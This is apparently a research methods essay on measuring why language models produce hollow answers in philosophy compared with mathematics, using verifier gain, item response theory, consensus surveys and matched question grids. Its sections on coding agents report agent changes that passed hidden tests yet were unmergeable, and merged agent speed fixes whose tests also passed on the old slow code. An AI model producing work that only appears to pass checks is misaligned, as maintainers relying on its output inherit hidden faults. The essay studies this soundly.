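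To score how well someone could check an answer, researchers can give a checker a question with a proposed answer, then record how long the verdict takes and how often it is right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, did something like this with language models in both roles. They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions. A solver model answered each question, and a verifier model judged the answer correct or incorrect. Their main score is the verifier gain:

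verifier gain = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

One measure of verifiability estimates how much a solver would improve if it kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer. The gains were higher for competition mathematics, school word problems, sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions in natural science, social science and common sense. A hard sudoku can take an hour to fill in but only moments to check, whereas checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Models also had no shortcut for checking the product of two matrices, so verifiability varies within mathematics.

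Unfortunately, verifier gain also depends on difficulty. The first term in the formula is

accuracy of the accepted answers = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + (1 − s) × w)

where s is the share of the solver's answers that are right, r is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and w is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, 90% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 40 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the gain is only about 9 points, because there was little left to improve. The verifier is equally good in both cases.

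A better score for comparing questions is r − w, which is 80 points in both cases. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers were more accurate on the tasks that solvers found easier, so this score still won't be independent of difficulty, and a study needs a separate difficulty score.

Researchers should also choose a verifier from a different family than the model whose answers it checks, because models were more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own. The Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked them while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of their answers.

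All nine sets of questions have known answers, but the question about the promise to the dead has no answer key, so its r and w are undefined. Entering a zero would be a mistake, because it would mean that verifiers tried to tell right answers from wrong ones and couldn't.

One substitute is to test how well a quick verdict predicts a slow one. A single expert rates an argument in ten minutes, a group of experts discusses it for hours, and the researchers compare the two ratings. If they usually match, experts can check such arguments fairly quickly. But the slow verdict is only an agreement among experts, so the verifiability score partly measures consensus.

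### Difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is the time a competent person needs to complete the task. It works well when the task has a clear end, such as a finished proof. In ethics, the writer decides when to stop, so a question can look easy just because the writer stopped early. Researchers can set a standard in advance and time people until their answers meet it. They also have to keep the failed attempts in the data, or the hardest questions will seem quick because only the fastest people finished them.

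Another score is the share of experts who get the question right, but this depends on which experts tried. A question that half of all professors can answer is harder than one that half of all undergraduates can. Item response theory, which test designers use to score exams, addresses this by estimating people's abilities and the questions' difficulties together:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

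Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For example, if a = 1, a person of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Software finds the values that best fit the record of who answered which questions correctly.

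Such scores already exist for some mathematics. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 American competition problems with difficulty scores estimated in this way from human success rates. They found that a simple formula could predict the scores from a language model's internal activity as it read the problem. The rank correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Researchers could use this to estimate the difficulty of new mathematics problems quickly, but Civelli and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result extends to areas where difficulty is more subjective.

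Item response theory doesn't automatically put two fields on one scale. Suppose mathematicians answer only mathematics questions and philosophers answer only philosophy questions. Adding 1 to every philosopher's ability (θ) and to every philosophy question's difficulty (b) leaves θ − b unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well. Nobody could tell from the answers whether philosophy is harder than mathematics. To compare the two, some people have to answer both sets of questions. Even then, someone with degrees in both subjects may be much better at one of them, which a single number for ability can't represent.

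A bigger problem is that success is undefined where experts don't agree on the answer. Counting the majority view as right would turn the difficulty score into a measure of consensus, because a question that divides experts evenly would look very hard even if every one of them found it easy to answer.

Existing difficulty scores sometimes also reflect consensus or data quality, so a study that uses one may not isolate difficulty. In *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 papers on training models with easy examples before hard ones. The papers' measures of difficulty included sentence length, reading level, model errors and disagreement among the people who labelled the examples. Toborek and colleagues conclude that these measures aren't interchangeable, and they found that many of the methods filtered out less useful text as well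 as ordering it by difficulty.

Researchers can get round the missing answers by rating arguments instead. Participants read a short argument and write the most serious objection they can find. Experts then rate the objections with a rubric like that of Cooper and colleagues, and an objection succeeds if it scores above a threshold, such as 0.7. Mathematicians can do the same task with flawed proofs. This defines success in both fields, so researchers can apply the formula above. However, the method measures how hard it is to criticise an answer, which may differ from how hard it is to give one, and it requires raters in both fields to have similar standards.

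Researchers shouldn't use a model's own success rate as the difficulty score. Lu and colleagues report that reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning, raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 35.4% on average. A model's success rate therefore partly reflects what its developers rewarded, and holding it fixed removes some of the effect of checkable reward that the study is trying to measure.

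### Data quality

Data quality is awkward to score for a single question because a question has no training text of its own. Researchers have to search the training data for passages on its topic, such as the ethics of promising. The score is the share of a random sample of these passages that experts rate as accurate, clear and substantive. If experts approve 30% of 200 sampled passages, the true share is probably between 24% and 36%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

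The ratings depend on the raters' taste, so on topics that divide philosophers, the score would partly reflect a lack of consensus. Asking raters whether a passage makes clear claims and supports them, rather than whether they believe the claims, should reduce this problem.

One group of people should rate the training text and another should rate the model's answers. Someone who finds all academic philosophy empty will rate both low, and philosophy will then appear to have bad data and hollow output even if it has neither. Adding more raters who share that view won't fix this, but separate groups will at least stop one person's dislikes from affecting both scores.

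Experts can read a few hundred passages per topic, but the training data may contain millions. A quality classifier, a small model that predicts how people would rate a text, can score all of them. But if its developers trained it to recognise textbooks, it may give high scores to formal vocabulary and tidy paragraphs, which hollow prose often has. Researchers can test it on planted hollow passages in each field, as they would a judge model, and should distrust it in any field where it misses many of them.

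The share of good text also doesn't measure how much good text there is. In a made-up example, a model trains on 2 billion words about web programming, of which 10% are good, and 20 million words about modal logic, of which 80% are good. Modal logic has the higher share, but web programming has 200 million good words and modal logic has only 16 million. Wei Dai's comparison with badly drawn hands concerns both scarcity and poor quality, so a test of it needs both the amount and the share. Developers also discard some sources and repeat others, so where records exist, researchers should count each passage as many times as the model was trained on it.

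Hollow output can lower data quality. People post models' answers on the web, and developers collect them as training text for later models. Bad text and hollow output could then be correlated even if the first models were hollow for some other reason. Scoring only text written before chatbots were common avoids most of this problem, but it gives a less accurate picture of a recent model's training data.

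### Consensus

Philosophy has unusually good data on consensus. For the 2020 PhilPapers survey, Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, invited 7,685 philosophers to answer up to 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,785 completed it. For each question, researchers can calculate the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave different answers:

spread = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

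Each p is the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards one answer. The spread is 0 if everyone agrees. With three possible answers, it can't exceed 0.67.

| Question | Yes | No | Other | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is capital punishment permissible? | 17.7% | 75.1% | 7.1% | 0.40 |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | 38.4% | 41.9% | 19.7% | 0.64 |

For capital punishment, the calculation is 1 − (0.177² + 0.751² + 0.071²), or 0.40. No test can prove an answer in either row, but philosophers agree much more about the first. A pair like this is useful because it varies consensus while keeping verifiability low.

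People who answered "other" rejected both options, but they may not agree with one another. If each of them held a different view, the spread for abstract objects would rise to 0.68 and the spread for capital punishment would stay at 0.40. The maximum spread also rises with the number of options, from 0.50 for two to 0.75 for four. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests Krippendorff's alpha for such comparisons because its correction for chance accounts for the number of answers.

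The survey has a more serious limitation for comparing philosophy with mathematics. Its questions had to be familiar to at least half of the philosophers it covered, and questions often become famous because people disagree about them. Chalmers points out that philosophers agree on many smaller questions, for example that knowledge isn't just justified true belief. But in the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered a question on the subject accepted or leaned towards that analysis, so even well-known examples of consensus need checking.

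There is no matching survey of mathematicians, but Chalmers offers a rough comparison. He judged in 2014 that mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert listed in 1900 and partly solved seven more, while none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book on philosophy had led to universal agreement. Hilbert and Russell chose their lists for different purposes, so a study of hollowness would do better to sample questions from both fields in the same way and survey experts in each.

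Measured consensus can also depend on who counts as an expert. About 80% of the respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers, so the results may be weak evidence of consensus in other traditions. Restricting the sample to specialists doesn't always change the results much. For example, 45% of all respondents favoured vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 49% of specialists in normative ethics.

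At least the survey shouldn't go out of date quickly. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, most views gained or lost less than 2 points. These are net changes, so people who switched in opposite directions could have cancelled each other out.

Consensus includes agreement on what a good answer looks like, as well as agreement on the answer itself. Researchers can measure the former by asking several experts to rate the same answers. In the dataset of Cooper and colleagues, one critique disputes the claim that approval voting (in which people vote for as many candidates as they like) frees voters from strategic thinking. The critique describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally and hates a third. If she is sure that the third will lose, she has a reason to vote only for her favourite. Four raters scored the strength of this objection from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall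 scores for the critique ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. They agreed that it was a fair but minor point, whatever they thought of approval voting.

This second kind of agreement is more relevant to the consensus explanation. If disagreement makes output hollow through preference reward, the disagreement that matters is among the people who rate answers for the developer, who may not be philosophers. A survey of professors is a better guide to disagreement in the training text than to disagreement among raters.

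### Why "conceptual" questions combine two causes

Some researchers would rather compare kinds of question than whole fields. Cooper and colleagues define a conceptual question as one that people can make progress on by considering arguments, but that has no realistically accessible true answer to compare with and no widely accepted method for resolving it. This definition includes whether humans have free will and excludes whether a chemical causes cancer. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. In the theory of voting, for example, what properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question, but whether a given set of properties is contradictory can be proved or disproved.

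The definition is useful for building a dataset, but it combines two of the causes: low verifiability, because a true answer is missing, and low consensus on how to proceed, because a method is missing. If a model's answers to conceptual questions are hollower than its other answers, either cause could be responsible. Comparing conceptual and non-conceptual questions about voting removes many differences between fields but doesn't separate these two causes.

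Researchers can score whether a question has a checkable answer separately from whether it has an agreed method, and look for questions that have only one of the two. Nobody has proved that chess is a draw with perfect play, for instance, but players broadly agree on how to analyse a position. Inflation forecasts can be checked, but there is no agreed method for making them.

### How the causes affect one another

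Separate scores would be enough if the four causes were independent. They probably aren't. In the diagram below, each arrow means "affects":

- verifiability → hollowness
- verifiability → consensus → hollowness
- verifiability → data quality → hollowness
- difficulty → hollowness
- difficulty → consensus → hollowness

The first arrow is the direct effect of verifiability: training on checks removes fluent non-answers. The second arrow runs from verifiability to consensus. Chalmers argues that proof and experiment have the "power to compel agreement" because they start from premises that nearly everyone accepts. A philosophical argument usually has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much, so it tends to leave them with a more sophisticated version of the same disagreement. If he is right, mathematicians agree partly because they can check. The third arrow, from verifiability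 to data quality, is also plausible. Readers of a programming forum can run the code in an answer and vote it down if it fails, so less bad code survives to become training text.

On this picture, verifiability acts partly through consensus and data quality. They are therefore mediators, and holding them fixed removes that part of the effect. Difficulty is a confound, because hard questions may be harder to check and may also produce hollower answers for other reasons. A study of verifiability should therefore hold difficulty fixed.

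But consensus could also come first. If mathematicians agree on proofs because they already share axioms and rules of inference, then consensus makes checking possible and is a confound. Researchers can resolve this conflict more easily if they separate agreement on methods, which mostly comes before checking, from agreement on answers, which mostly comes after it. Shared axioms are then a confound, and settled disputes are a mediator. Some cases will still be unclear, because a successful check can persuade people to adopt the method behind it.

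### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every score runs from 0 to 1, the scores contain no errors, and all the questions are equally difficult. Raising verifiability from 0 to 1 has three effects on the share of hollow answers:

| Path | Calculation | Change in hollowness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.20 |
| Through consensus | consensus rises by 0.60, and each unit of it changes hollowness by −0.30 | −0.18 |
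| Through data quality | data quality rises by 0.50, and each unit of it changes hollowness by −0.20 | −0.10 |
| **Total** | | **−0.48** |

If 60% of answers are hollow where nobody can check anything, only 12% are hollow where checking is easy. Suppose also that consensus and data quality don't affect each other. A regression then reports a different effect of verifiability depending on what it holds fixed:

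| Held fixed | Reported effect of verifiability |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.48 |
| Data quality | −0.38 |
| Consensus | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.20 |

None of these figures is a mistake. The total effect of −0.48 measures how much less hollow models' philosophy would be if philosophers had always been able to check their answers, and so had settled many disputes and published better text. The direct effect of −0.20 measures how much less hollow it would be if developers could check the answers, but philosophers disagreed as much as they do now and the training text stayed the same. The direct effect matters more to a developer deciding whether to build an automatic test, since the test won't change what philosophers have already written.

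A reader who sees only −0.20 might conclude that verifiability is a minor cause, while one who sees only −0.48 might expect a new test to work much better than it would.

Now suppose that consensus and good text came first and made checking possible, while every measured number stays the same. The regression still gives −0.48 with neither held fixed and −0.20 with both. But −0.20 is now the whole effect of verifiability, and the remaining −0.28 is due to consensus and data quality. Both situations produce the same table, so researchers can't tell them apart by collecting more data of the same kind. They need evidence about what came first, such as whether experts agreed before anyone could check their answers.

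Holding a mediator fixed can also bias the results if something the researchers didn't measure affects both the mediator and hollowness. For instance, precise vocabulary might help experts agree and also help models write definite answers. A field that reached high consensus without any checks is then likely to have unusually precise vocabulary. If a study compares it with a checkable field that has the same consensus, the vocabulary will make the uncheckable field's output less hollow, and the study will underestimate the direct effect of checking. Measuring vocabulary and adjusting for it would remove this bias, but other unmeasured factors could cause the same problem.

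### Choosing before seeing the data

Since the choice can more than double the reported effect, researchers shouldn't make it after seeing which version they prefer. They can follow a simple rule. First, they describe the change whose effect they want to know, in terms as concrete as the two questions above. Then they hold fixed anything that came before that change and affects both the cause and hollowness. They leave free anything that the change would alter in the real world, and they hold fixed anything that it would leave alone. For a study of verifiability, the rule gives these choices:

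| Factor | If philosophers had always been able to check | If only developers gained a check now |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people | Hold fixed | Hold fixed |
| Agreement on methods that came before the check | Hold fixed | Hold fixed |
| Agreement on answers | Leave free | Hold fixed |
| Data quality | Leave free | Hold fixed |
| Use of checkable reward in training | Leave free | Leave free |
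| The model's own accuracy | Leave free | Leave free |

The last two rows are easy to get wrong. Developers can use a checkable reward only where a check exists, so the reward is the main way verifiability could directly affect a model. Holding the reward fixed would remove most of the effect that the neglect explanation predicts. Holding the model's accuracy fixed would cause a similar problem, because accuracy is a result of training.

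When researchers can't tell which of two factors came first, they should report both versions of the analysis and say in advance which one is the main result. They should put the diagram and the list of controls in a dated public record before anyone calculates a hollowness score.

The list of variables to hold fixed also has to change with the cause being studied. In a study of consensus, verifiability is a confounder because being able to check an answer may both settle disputes and reduce hollowness. Data quality may be a mediator, since editors and developers who agree on a standard can use it to filter text. A single regression that includes all four causes gives at best the direct effect of each, and adding up those effects will usually miss some of the effect a cause has through the others.

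The direct effect of verifiability, with data quality and consensus held fixed, is the fairer test of the four explanations as critics usually put them. The claim that nobody can check a philosophical answer during training is about training itself, and it competes with the claims that the text is worse and that experts disagree. If verifiability also improves the text and settles disputes, counting those effects toward it would credit it with evidence for the rival explanations. The total effect, which includes those effects, is the better measure for explaining why philosophy differs from mathematics in the first place.

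## Comparing questions matched for difficulty

Philosophical questions may get hollower answers because they are harder. Researchers can test this by comparing philosophical and mathematical questions of equal difficulty. But if the philosophical answers are still hollower, the cause could be any other difference between the two fields. A better design takes both checkable and uncheckable questions from each field.

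### The two-by-two grid

| | Checkable | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | If every subsequence of a sequence has a further subsequence that converges to 0, does the sequence converge to 0? | Is it more natural to define continuity with distances or with open sets? |
| **Philosophy** | What does act utilitarianism imply about breaking a promise to a dead person, if nobody will find out and two people will be slightly happier? | Is act utilitarianism right? |

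Act utilitarianism is the view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being. It implies that you should break this promise, and anyone who knows the theory can check that answer in a minute. A question about whether an argument is valid would also fit in this cell. The answer to the checkable mathematics question is yes, and the proof is short. No proof can show which definition of continuity is more natural, although mathematicians can give reasons, such as that the open-set definition also works in spaces without distances.

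Suppose the questions in all four cells are equally hard. If difficulty is the only cause of hollow output, answers should be about equally hollow in all four. If the cause is that answers can't be checked, those in the uncheckable column should be hollower in both fields. If the cause is bad text, those in the philosophy row should be hollower in both columns.

In this example, all the numbers are invented:

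| Share of hollow answers | Checkable | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | 8% | 26% |
| **Philosophy** | 12% | 30% |

The rate of hollow answers is 18 points higher for uncheckable questions than for checkable ones in both fields, and 4 points higher in philosophy than in mathematics for both kinds of question. If nine in ten ordinary mathematics questions were checkable and one in ten philosophy questions were, a plain comparison would find 9.8% hollow answers in mathematics and 28.2% in philosophy. The mix of questions would account for 14.4 points of that 18.4-point gap, and other differences between the fields would account for the remaining 4.

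Answers in the checkable philosophy cell could also be as hollow as those in the two uncheckable cells. The neglect version of the verifiability explanation predicts this if developers trained models with checkable rewards in mathematics but not in philosophy, and the training didn't carry over. Researchers should therefore record which cells contain questions similar to those that developers are known to have used with checkable rewards.

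### From candidate questions to matched sets

Researchers who write their own questions may make the uncheckable ones vaguer without noticing, and vague questions tend to get vague answers. It is safer to sample questions from exam papers and seminar handouts, then have an editor who doesn't know the hypothesis give them all a similar length and form. Each question should ask for an explanation of about 150 words, because a bare "yes" is too short to judge for hollowness.

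Two specialists then independently sort the questions into checkable and uncheckable. A question is checkable if they can write down in advance what would show an answer to be wrong, and they agree when they apply that test to sample answers. Researchers should drop any question that the specialists sort differently.

The next step is a pilot study to measure difficulty. People who know both subjects, such as graduates of joint degrees, write objections to sample answers from all four cells, including the checkable ones, so that difficulty scores can be compared across cells. Experts rate the objections, and an item response theory model estimates the scores from their ratings.

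The researchers then form sets of four questions, one from each cell, whose scores are within, say, five points of each other. They should finish this before any model answers a question, so that nobody can choose the sets that give the result they want.

### Grading and analysis

Graders shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote an answer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers about changes that had already passed automatic tests. They were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if an AI had written it, for all eight types of change. For reorganised code, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 rated it higher. Because the bias varied with the type of work, it could distort the comparison between cells of the grid, whereas a bias of equal size in every cell would do little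 harm.

Mixing human answers in with the model's also helps. If graders call 5% of good human answers hollow in mathematics and 20% in philosophy, they are probably applying different standards, and the researchers can correct for the difference.

For the analysis, let MC and MU be the shares of hollow answers to checkable and uncheckable mathematics questions, and PC and PU the same for philosophy. Then

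effect of lacking a check = ½ × [(MU − MC) + (PU − PC)]

difference between fields in that effect = (PU − PC) − (MU − MC)

The second quantity is much harder to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of hollow answers has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across the questions in each cell. With 50 matched sets, the margin of error is about 7 points for the effect of lacking a check and 14 points for the difference between fields. Reducing the second margin to 7 points would take 200 sets. Asking the model for 20 answers to every question wouldn't replace the extra sets, because repeated answers don't reduce the variation between questions.

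### Two questions about one argument

Checkable and uncheckable questions can concern the same few lines of text, which also makes the relevant training text similar. For example, the dataset of Cooper and colleagues includes an argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. A reader can check that the argument is valid by confirming that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but no formal test settles whether it really derives an "ought" from an "is".

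Claude Opus 4 got the first of these right, but on the second it endorsed the mistaken objection to the first premise. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, though it was also one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset. They think the model reached its conclusion without much thought, and found that worked examples in the prompt prevented some failures of this kind. At least part of the problem was therefore a lack of effort, which the grid doesn't measure. The mistake also wasn't hollow, because it was a definite claim.

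Researchers could write many such pairs from the dataset, which covers decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. For example, they could use its text on approval voting to ask whether a voter sometimes gains by leaving out a candidate she likes, and whether approval voting is the best system. A single worked example can settle the first question, but no example can settle the second.

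Researchers should be more careful about reusing the critiques as sample answers. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that Cooper and colleagues wrote are almost always strong, so a grader could do well by recognising the author.

### Code that passes the tests

In the closest existing study to this design, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared two ways of grading the same programming work. Tests can check whether code does its job but can't easily check the quality of its documentation, so a single programming task has both checkable and uncheckable parts.

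METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two open-source projects. The programmers who maintain the projects had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR checked the agent's code with tests that the programmers had written for their own solutions and that the agent had not seen. The code passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online.

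METR's staff then picked one attempt per issue at random and reviewed 15 of the 18 by hand, skipping three for lack of time. None of the 15 was ready to merge into the project without substantial extra work.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
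| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

(The documentation row leaves out two tasks that needed none.)

One of the changes that passed was a function for cutting up text without splitting an emoji in half. It passed all 26 human tests and did the same job as the maintainers' version. But it was longer, didn't use a helper function the project already had, and lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average estimate was 26 minutes for the four changes that passed and 42 minutes for all 15.

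Comparing the two methods of grading holds constant the model, the field, the project, the issue and the time that a person needed for the whole issue. However, the parts of an issue may differ in difficulty, and METR didn't time people on the documentation and the main function separately. The two standards also differ in strictness, because a mergeable change must have none of the five faults. If a hypothetical agent had an 80% chance of avoiding each fault, and the faults were independent, only 33% of its changes would be mergeable, although it would be equally good at everything. So the contrast between 38% and zero exaggerates the effect of verifiability.

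The separate faults are more informative, and they don't fully fit the verifiability explanation. Programs can check formatting and types automatically, and METR had told the agent to run any such checks that the project provided. Yet formatting and type errors were almost as common as faults in the documentation, so having a check available evidently wasn't enough to prevent them. Perhaps the model's developers had never trained it on checks of that kind, but with only 15 changes the pattern could also be chance.

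Only four of the reviewed changes had passed the tests. None of the four was mergeable, but the true rate of mergeable changes among those that pass could still be as high as about 60%. METR also selected issues with good human-written tests, and such issues may be more clearly defined than most. Both projects are large and have very high standards for documentation and style. The agent was basic, and the reviewers knew that a model had written the code.

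Most of these faults aren't hollowness either, since missing documentation is absent rather than hollow. In code, a test that can't detect the problem it was written for is closer to hollow output. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes by coding agents meant to make programs faster. In 17 of 28 merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. Those tests may have guarded against breaking something else, but they gave no evidence that the fix worked.

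### What maintainers accept

A larger follow-up in 2026 removed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. Since these changes had been good enough to merge, the 68% serves as a baseline for adjusting the models' acceptance rates. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, for instance, the adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the model-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had bugs that the tests had missed, so weak tests explain part of the gap between passing the tests and being accepted.

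The follow-up used models from 2024 and 2025 and issues from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of programming problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the collection as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training. A model that has memorized the original solution could satisfy both the tests and the maintainers without being good at either kind of work.

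More recent scores come from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also wrote the criteria for a mergeable change. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other changes get partial credit for qualities such as style and readability. Tests check some criteria and judge models check others, so maintainers don't review each change.

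One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 failed a blocking criterion because it used the new function for only the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the other lines the old way. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will move.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. These scores are averages of partial credit, not shares of mergeable changes. Separate pass rates for the criteria that tests can apply and those that need judgment would be more useful for a study of verifiability. They would amount to a much larger version of METR's table of faults.

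The rate at which projects merge AI-written code in everyday work is not a reliable measure of its quality, because merge decisions aren't independent judgments of quality. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 78% of merged agent-written changes were merged by whoever had submitted them, compared with 58% of human-written ones. Rejections are also hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most of the changes they had marked as slop without comment, and closed some only because they looked AI-written. Projects also merge bad changes. Of the 30 merged speed fixes that *Merged, Not Measured* timed, nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

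METR has since included a philosophical task in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models did better at coding. The difference fits all four explanations, and it concerns how well models judge arguments rather than how hollow their own writing is. It is also a reason to have people grade the philosophy cells.

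### Questions that only look equally hard

A pilot study measures difficulty with some error, and this causes a problem called regression to the mean. Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 100, and that the average is 40 in mathematics and 60 in philosophy. (These numbers are invented.) The researchers pair questions that scored 50. For mathematics that is an unusually high score, and some of those questions got it because the participants happened to have a bad day. For philosophy it is unusually low, and some of those questions got it by good luck. The best estimate of the true difficulty is

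expected true difficulty = field average + reliability × (observed score − field average)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between questions. With a reliability of 0.7, the expected true difficulty is 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 47 for the mathematics questions and 60 − 0.7 × 10 = 53 for the philosophy questions. The match has removed only 14 points of the original 20-point difference. If hollowness rises by one point for each point of difficulty, philosophy will look 6 points hollower even if difficulty is the only cause.

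Adding participants reduces the bias, but adding questions doesn't, because every pair has the same bias. Doubling the number of participants raises the reliability to about 0.82 and cuts the remaining difference to 3.5 points, and quadrupling it cuts the difference to about 2 points. Researchers can also match questions on expected true difficulty instead of raw score. To get a true difficulty of 50 in both fields, they would pair mathematics questions that scored about 54 with philosophy questions that scored about 46.

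This correction needs the reliability within each field. If the scores in each field have a standard deviation of 10, pooling the two fields would give a reliability of 0.85, which is too high because the difference between the fields then counts as real variation. Using it would leave part of the bias in place. A good final check is to test the chosen questions again on new participants. The match has failed if the philosophy questions now turn out to be harder.

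The same bias can arise between the columns if uncheckable questions are harder on average, so researchers should make the correction separately for each of the four cells.

### Matches that represent neither field

Matching also discards many questions. In the example above, only about a quarter of the questions in each field would score between 45 and 55. The remaining philosophy questions are unusually easy for their field and the remaining mathematics questions are unusually hard for theirs, so the result may not apply to a typical question in either field. METR's study has a similar limit, because an issue with thorough tests isn't a typical programming job.

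Researchers can match questions at several levels of difficulty, such as 35, 50 and 65, and see whether the gap changes. A gap that is similar at every level is more likely to hold for the fields as a whole, whereas a single average would not show that a gap appears only among hard questions. Researchers should also report what share of each field's questions were matched, and have the model answer a sample of the unmatched ones.

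### Questions that are hard for people but not for models

Two questions can be equally hard for people while one is much harder for a model, because the other may have appeared hundreds of times in the model's training text. A question that looks simple can also be hard for a model, as with the task about printing warnings, which a strong model repeatedly failed. The size of the required change isn't a reliable guide to difficulty either. FrontierCode's tasks need smaller changes than those of another benchmark, DeepSWE, but are harder for agents.

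How difficult a task is for people depends on who does it. METR timed maintainers who knew their projects well, while its earlier research timed contractors who were new to the code. METR expects the contractors' times to make tasks look harder than they are. If specialists did the mathematics pilot and students did the philosophy pilot, philosophy would look harder for the same reason.

Using the same participants for every cell solves this last problem. Researchers can deal with memorised answers by changing the details of familiar questions, for example by replacing a famous thought experiment with a new case that has the same structure.

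Researchers can also match the questions on difficulty for models, using a checkpoint from before any training with checkable rewards, because the finished model's success rate partly reflects that training. The checkpoint can do the same objection-writing task as the human participants. But its success will depend partly on how much good text about each topic was in its training data, so this second match is suitable for isolating verifiability but not for measuring the effect of data quality.

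### Uncheckable questions that experts agree on

Even a perfect match on difficulty leaves consensus free to vary. Experts disagree about most uncheckable questions, so a hollower uncheckable column could be due to the missing check or to the disagreement. The remedy is to split that column in two:

| Uncheckable questions | Experts mostly agree | Experts divide |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | Should 1 count as a prime number? | Should 0 count as a natural number? |
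| **Philosophy** | Is slavery wrong? | Is act utilitarianism right? |

Mathematicians almost all exclude 1 from the primes, mainly because including it would complicate many theorems, but no proof shows that this is the better definition. They remain divided over whether 0 is a natural number. If the lack of a check causes hollowness, answers to both kinds of question should be hollow, but if disagreement causes it, only answers to the questions that divide experts should be.

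People often agree about a question because it is easy, so the agreed questions may be easier than the others. Researchers therefore have to pilot and match them in the same way. The training text about them may also be better. Researchers can sample that text, have experts rate it, and choose questions with similar ratings.

Finally, the researchers have to confirm that experts agree, and a small panel isn't enough. If all ten members of a panel give the same answer, the level of agreement in the profession could still be as low as 70%. If all members of a 40-person panel agree, it is probably above 90%.

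## Comparing many fields at once with regression

A matched comparison of philosophy and mathematics involves only two fields, so any other peculiarity of philosophy could affect the result. Regression can use dozens of fields at once, but it can separate the causes only if they don't always occur together. In most fields, questions that are hard to check are usually also hard to answer, and experts usually disagree about them, so the most useful fields are the exceptions to this pattern.

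### Fields that break the usual pattern

| Field | How it breaks the pattern | Causes it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Construction problems in combinatorics | Easy to check but hard to solve | Verifiability and difficulty |
| Research ethics | Hard to check, but experts agree on much of it | Verifiability and consensus |
| Election forecasting | The vote settles the answer, but forecasters disagree beforehand | Verifiability and consensus |
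| Programming in rare languages | Easy to check, but good text is scarce | Verifiability and data quality |
| Film reviewing | Easy, but critics disagree | Difficulty and consensus |
| Self-help | Easy, but much of the text is poor | Difficulty and data quality |
| Everyday nutrition | Dietitians agree on the basics, but much of the popular text is poor | Consensus and data quality |

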